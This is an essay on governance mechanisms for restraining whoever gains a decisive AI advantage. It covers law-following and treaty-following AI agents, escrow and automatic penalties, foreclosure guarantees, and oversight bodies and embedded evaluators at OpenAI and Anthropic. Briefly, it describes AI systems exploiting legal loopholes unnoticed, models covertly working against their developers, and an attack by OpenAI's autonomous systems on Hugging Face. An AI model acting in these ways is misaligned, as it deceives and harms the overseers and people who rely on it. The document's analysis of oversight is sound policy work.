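Rulers have often depended on people who might refuse an order, and AI systems could be built to refuse too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in government should serve their superiors but refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They point out that suing the government afterwards is a weak safeguard because legal immunity often protects the state and its officials.

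Earlier proposals of this kind usually relied on programmers to translate a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary because AI systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that before a government trusts AI agents with its powers, it should check that they will obey the law even when told not to.

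Law-following agents might stop a president who ordered them to arrest the opposition without legal grounds. But many of the rulers in the historical cases had the law on their side. Hitler cited the banking act when he dismissed Schacht, and Singapore's government amended the constitution within seven weeks of losing in court. Such agents would presumably have helped both. The proposal protects people best where the ruler needs others' consent to change the most important laws.

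A treaty is harder for one government to rewrite. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. If other countries could verify this, they might need less intrusive inspections of the agents. Patell and Guest similarly suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Even an easily removed rule would signal something about the government's intentions, and the signal would be stronger if removing the rule required a public process and very few people could use the unrestricted version.

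A capable AI might still find ways to do what its ruler wants without technically breaking the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that threats of punishment will not prevent this, because people may never notice what the AI has done. The AI would have to treat obeying the law as a duty, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that or test for it reliably.

Patell and Guest give an example of such a loophole. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about any "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

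### Deposits and automatic penalties

A government could also place something valuable in escrow with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with this.

If a government backs its promise with a deposit that it gets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break the promise the next day. It might instead keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. It could leave them there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

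Another difficulty is setting a deposit that will still matter once AI has made the country much richer. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.

The third difficulty is that a powerful enough government could take its deposit back by force. The host might destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on another country, so the attacker would have to strike both places at once. But the host would need the courage to provoke a country that had just shown its strength.

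An automatic penalty would take effect without anyone needing the courage to impose it. Patell and Guest describe a switch that would cut the power to a country's military data centres if sensors detected that it had attacked first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. However, an enemy could trigger a switch by faking evidence that the country had attacked first, and so disable its defences.

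Weapons could also have limits built into them. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack would have to detect attacks reliably, and its owner might try to fool it. A missile that disables itself on entering another country's airspace would only have to track its own location. In both cases, rivals would also need to know that the country had no large stock of weapons without such limits.

### Making abuse impossible

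A decisive advantage might be worth more than any deposit or penalty, so Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which are steps taken now that would make later abuse impossible. A guarantee that worked perfectly would hold no matter how much the holder wanted to break its promise.

A country could guarantee that its AI systems will never be able to do certain things, such as design weapons that would overwhelm its rivals. But systems may acquire these abilities as they become more capable in general, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Alternatively, the country could guarantee that its systems will always refuse to use such abilities, but developers can't yet ensure this.

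Rivals would also have to believe the guarantee. They would need to inspect the country's AI systems, but the country would want to keep secret how it built them. Even a thorough inspection might soon be out of date, because the country could retrain its systems after the inspectors left.

Hidden systems are harder still, because rivals would need to know that there was no secret data centre anywhere. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests looking for unmonitored facilities using satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and records of chip sales. These methods are probably best at finding large sites. Training a powerful model secretly would take many chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that someone might be able to steal a finished model by tampering with just one device.

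An AI system that refuses to help with weapons could still contribute to them indirectly. For example, it might invent a cheap, very strong material for aircraft that human engineers then use to build better missiles. A complete guarantee would have to cover inventions like this one, and that restriction could also block a lot of useful research.

The system might also help to build a successor without these limits. To prevent this, each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult to achieve across many generations. It would also be dangerous, because the same technique could lock in bad rules. A dictator could use it to make every future system loyal to the regime, and well-meaning developers could make a mistake that they would be unable to correct.

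A partial guarantee may still be useful. If a surprise attack would probably fail, a rival has less reason to fear one, even if it can't rule one out.

| Proposal | Who can remove the safeguard? | Who can punish a breach? | Can a breach be seen? | Would it survive a decisive advantage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert board | The holder | People the holder still needs | Only if the holder shares information or the abuse is obvious | Probably not |
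| Coalition board | Its member governments, within its voting rules | Members that control chips or troops | If members have full access to the project | Only while other members keep that control |
| Chips with shared keys | All the key-holders together | The other governments | On registered chips | Until someone gets around the locks or makes other chips |
| Law-following AI | Anyone who can retrain it | Courts or treaty partners, if they still have power | Not if the AI finds a subtle loophole | Only if the holder can't retrain it |
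| Escrow | The host of the deposit | The host | If the breach is public | Only if the deposit is large enough and out of reach |

### Agreeing before anyone has won

Some of these limits are much easier to agree on before anyone knows who will have the advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever gains the advantage will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

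Suppose a government values controlling everything at 100 and controlling a fifth at 50. Before the race is decided, it would prefer a guaranteed fifth to a one-in-five chance of everything, which is worth only 20 to it. Once it has won, it can keep everything, so it has no reason to offer its rival a share.

An early agreement solves only the problem of consent. The winner would still gain by breaking it, so the rivals would also need to use their early bargaining power to get something that lasts, such as control over part of the chip supply. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about countries that are falling behind. Such a country might accept a promise that the leader won't develop any technology known to threaten its nuclear deterrent. But by the time an unforeseen threat appeared, the country would be too weak to demand a new promise. It may do better to insist from the start on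 limits that keep the two countries roughly equal.

The same applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this agreement will weaken as it becomes clearer who stands to gain. *The Closing Window* predicts that AI companies will become more powerful and lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own systems to influence public opinion.

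Chile and Singapore show how much timing can matter. Pinochet accepted the junta's unanimity rule in the 1970s, when he still needed the other commanders, and they could defend it later. Singapore's ruling party created the elected presidency when it already dominated parliament, and never brought into force the clause that would have let voters protect the president's powers.

### Leaving room for emergencies and mistakes

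There is also a good case against binding the holder too tightly. People will write these rules before they understand the technology well, and some of the rules will be wrong. Even a sound rule can be too rigid in a crisis, as Rogoff argued about central bankers who care only about inflation.

If every major government has to sign new rules for AI chips, the one least worried about a danger can block a rule against it. Suppose researchers discover that a common training method is unsafe. If four governments sign a ban but a fifth refuses, the chips will go on allowing the method. Aarne and Petrie also consider chips whose rules could only become looser over time. Users would not have to fear oppressive new rules, but nobody could add a restriction when a new danger appeared.

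Automatic penalties could turn a false alarm into a disaster. Giving someone the power to cancel a penalty would reduce this risk, but a government with a decisive advantage might seize that power or pressure whoever held it.

Forethought suggests making the first arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as governments did with Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. Governments could then design a permanent system with more experience and better AI advice. But by then the countries in charge might have little reason to give anything up, so the agreement would need to state what happens if the talks fail.

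Emergency powers raise the same difficulty. The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator for up to six months to deal with a crisis, but not to change the constitution. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus took the post, won the war in sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that the system worked because other Romans could hold a dictator to these limits. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted the emergency because the rules for ending them were weaker than the rules for granting them. An emergency exception for AI would be safer if it expired automatically and only people outside the holder's control could renew it.

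Flexibility can also be a convenient excuse. Singapore's government gave the need to correct mistakes as a reason for leaving the president's powers unprotected.

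## Do the overseers that AI companies appoint bind them?

AI companies are easier to punish than autocrats. Courts can order them to pay damages, regulators can investigate them, investors can withhold money, and staff and customers can leave for a competitor. Hitler faced few such risks when he dismissed Schacht.

AI company leaders still resemble these autocrats in that they have set up boards, trusts and teams of outside evaluators to oversee them, and they help write these overseers' powers. These bodies already exist, while most designs for restraining a future holder of a decisive advantage are only sketches. One of them has openly tried to remove its company's chief executive.

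### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money but left the nonprofit's board in charge. Most directors could not hold shares, and the board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented this as a safeguard. "The board can fire me," he said in June 2023. "I think that's important."

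On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A law firm later reviewed the decision and concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but almost no leverage. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but OpenAI ran on its computers, and it had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, according to The Decoder. Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a valuation of about $86 billion, and they might well have pulled out if Altman had gone. On 20 November Microsoft offered him a job. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss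 Altman.

By the night of 21 November, Altman had his job back. Of the four directors who had fired him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, like the captains in Myerson's model, but they aimed the threat at the board that oversaw Altman. He lost very little by overriding the board because the people who could have punished him wanted him back.

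The directors made this more likely by explaining so little. Employees could not rally behind the board, as Hadfield and Weingast describe, without knowing what line Altman had crossed. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Some employees might have reacted differently if they had known this then, though many also had shares to sell.

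### What the board became

According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return started the company's effort to restructure. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of the business. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California enforce charity law and could have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

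OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' returns. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27% of the company.

The attorneys general won 20 concessions from OpenAI. The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the restructuring, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*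 (2025).

In the clearest known case of somebody stopping OpenAI from doing what it wanted, the company had announced its plan and changed course when two officials with the power to sue objected. OpenAI had not appointed either official. It still ended the cap on its investors' returns, which they badly wanted.

The nonprofit's powers over the company look weaker because the two boards overlap. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that in October 2025 they had the same members, except for the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sat only on the nonprofit's board. To remove the company's directors, the nonprofit's directors would have had to dismiss themselves. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings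 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The others could still sit on both. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business.

Some evidence against Weissman's view came out in 2026, when Kolter testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the safety committee had used its authority to delay model releases. Not For Private Gain (2026) treats his testimony as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job, and the group has no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI.

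This is the best public evidence that an overseer inside an AI company has blocked anything. Whether it amounts to constraint depends on what management wanted. If OpenAI's own safety staff had already asked for two more weeks of testing, the committee approved a delay that nobody opposed, and the gain from overriding it (G) was close to zero. If executives were hurrying to beat a competitor and the committee made them wait, it constrained them. Even then, a short delay is a much smaller demand than cancelling a model that cost billions of dollars to train, which the committee has not publicly done.

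### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Trustees choose their successors and have no financial stake in the company.

The trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number it could elect was to grow to a majority of the board as time passed and the company raised more money. The trustees do not approve models or run the company. If they thought Anthropic was about to release something dangerous, they would have to appoint directors who agreed with them, and those directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could take weeks, which may be too long in an emergency.

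The trust has used its power to appoint directors, choosing Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Management probably welcomed both. There is no public case of the trust removing a director, forcing an unwanted one on the company or stopping a release. As with a central bank that has never openly disagreed with the president, this record does not show whether the trustees constrain management.

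A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained this as a precaution because the institution is experimental, and said the required majority would rise as the trust's powers grew. There is a good argument for some kind of override, because trustees whom nobody can remove might turn out to be foolish or corrupt. But this one gives shareholders power over the trust when they may lose money if the company slows down.

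How much protection remains depends on who holds the votes. Founders who believed in the trust could refuse to help other shareholders weaken it. At OpenAI, though, the chief executive, staff and investors wanted the same thing, and they had to threaten a mass resignation to get it. At Anthropic, a similar coalition with enough votes could lawfully change the trust.

### Evaluators inside the companies

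OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but outside evaluators can only examine a company's models and tell others what they find. Their warnings can still restrain a company if someone who hears them is able to punish it.

Both companies promised evaluators much more access in September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman soon made a similar pledge.

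They then bargained over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), evaluators Anthropic had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but the company kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work.

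Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports these terms.

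METR had already changed something Anthropic wrote. In May 2026, it reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It noted, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its comments. But the model was already on sale, and METR had no say in whether Anthropic kept selling it.

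The first large report under the new arrangement was less open than the October terms might suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could also publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that a lot is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

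The report still had some effect. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build its own successors and led to calls for new regulation. If legislators respond, METR will have informed people who can block the companies and led them to use that power.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. OpenAI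 can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The terms differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out what each organisation agreed to.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
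| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Information in preset categories | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can reveal about its limits | Whether it thinks redactions are justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

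Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of another safety research group, who objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news might reasonably keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

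Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can also bring it complaints about access. This may matter more than the length of the visit, because the committee can halt a release and will hear from experts whose findings management cannot edit. Keefer and Stasavage's model may help explain why the two bodies together could work better than either alone, if the committee is willing to act.

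### What a law would add

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their agency can fine it, restrict its business or remove its managers. As SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The article adds that METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies, which METR acknowledges.

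A company can also decline to take part. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model for voluntary testing by a leading British safety institute.

A law could require every large developer to admit evaluators, define what a developer may redact, and forbid developers from ending evaluators' access because they dislike the findings. It could also change who pays for the evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but a small nonprofit may struggle to work for free at every company for years.

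Existing laws provide some outside oversight. California's 2025 law on advanced AI makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require outside audits. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Commission can also fine the developer and order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

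Such laws should bind a company better than central bank statutes bind an autocrat, because a company cannot amend the law or replace the judges, though it can lobby. But the laws work only if regulators use their powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, who could have forced it to change but did not do so in time. And a law enforced by the government offers little protection if the government wants to misuse the company's AI.
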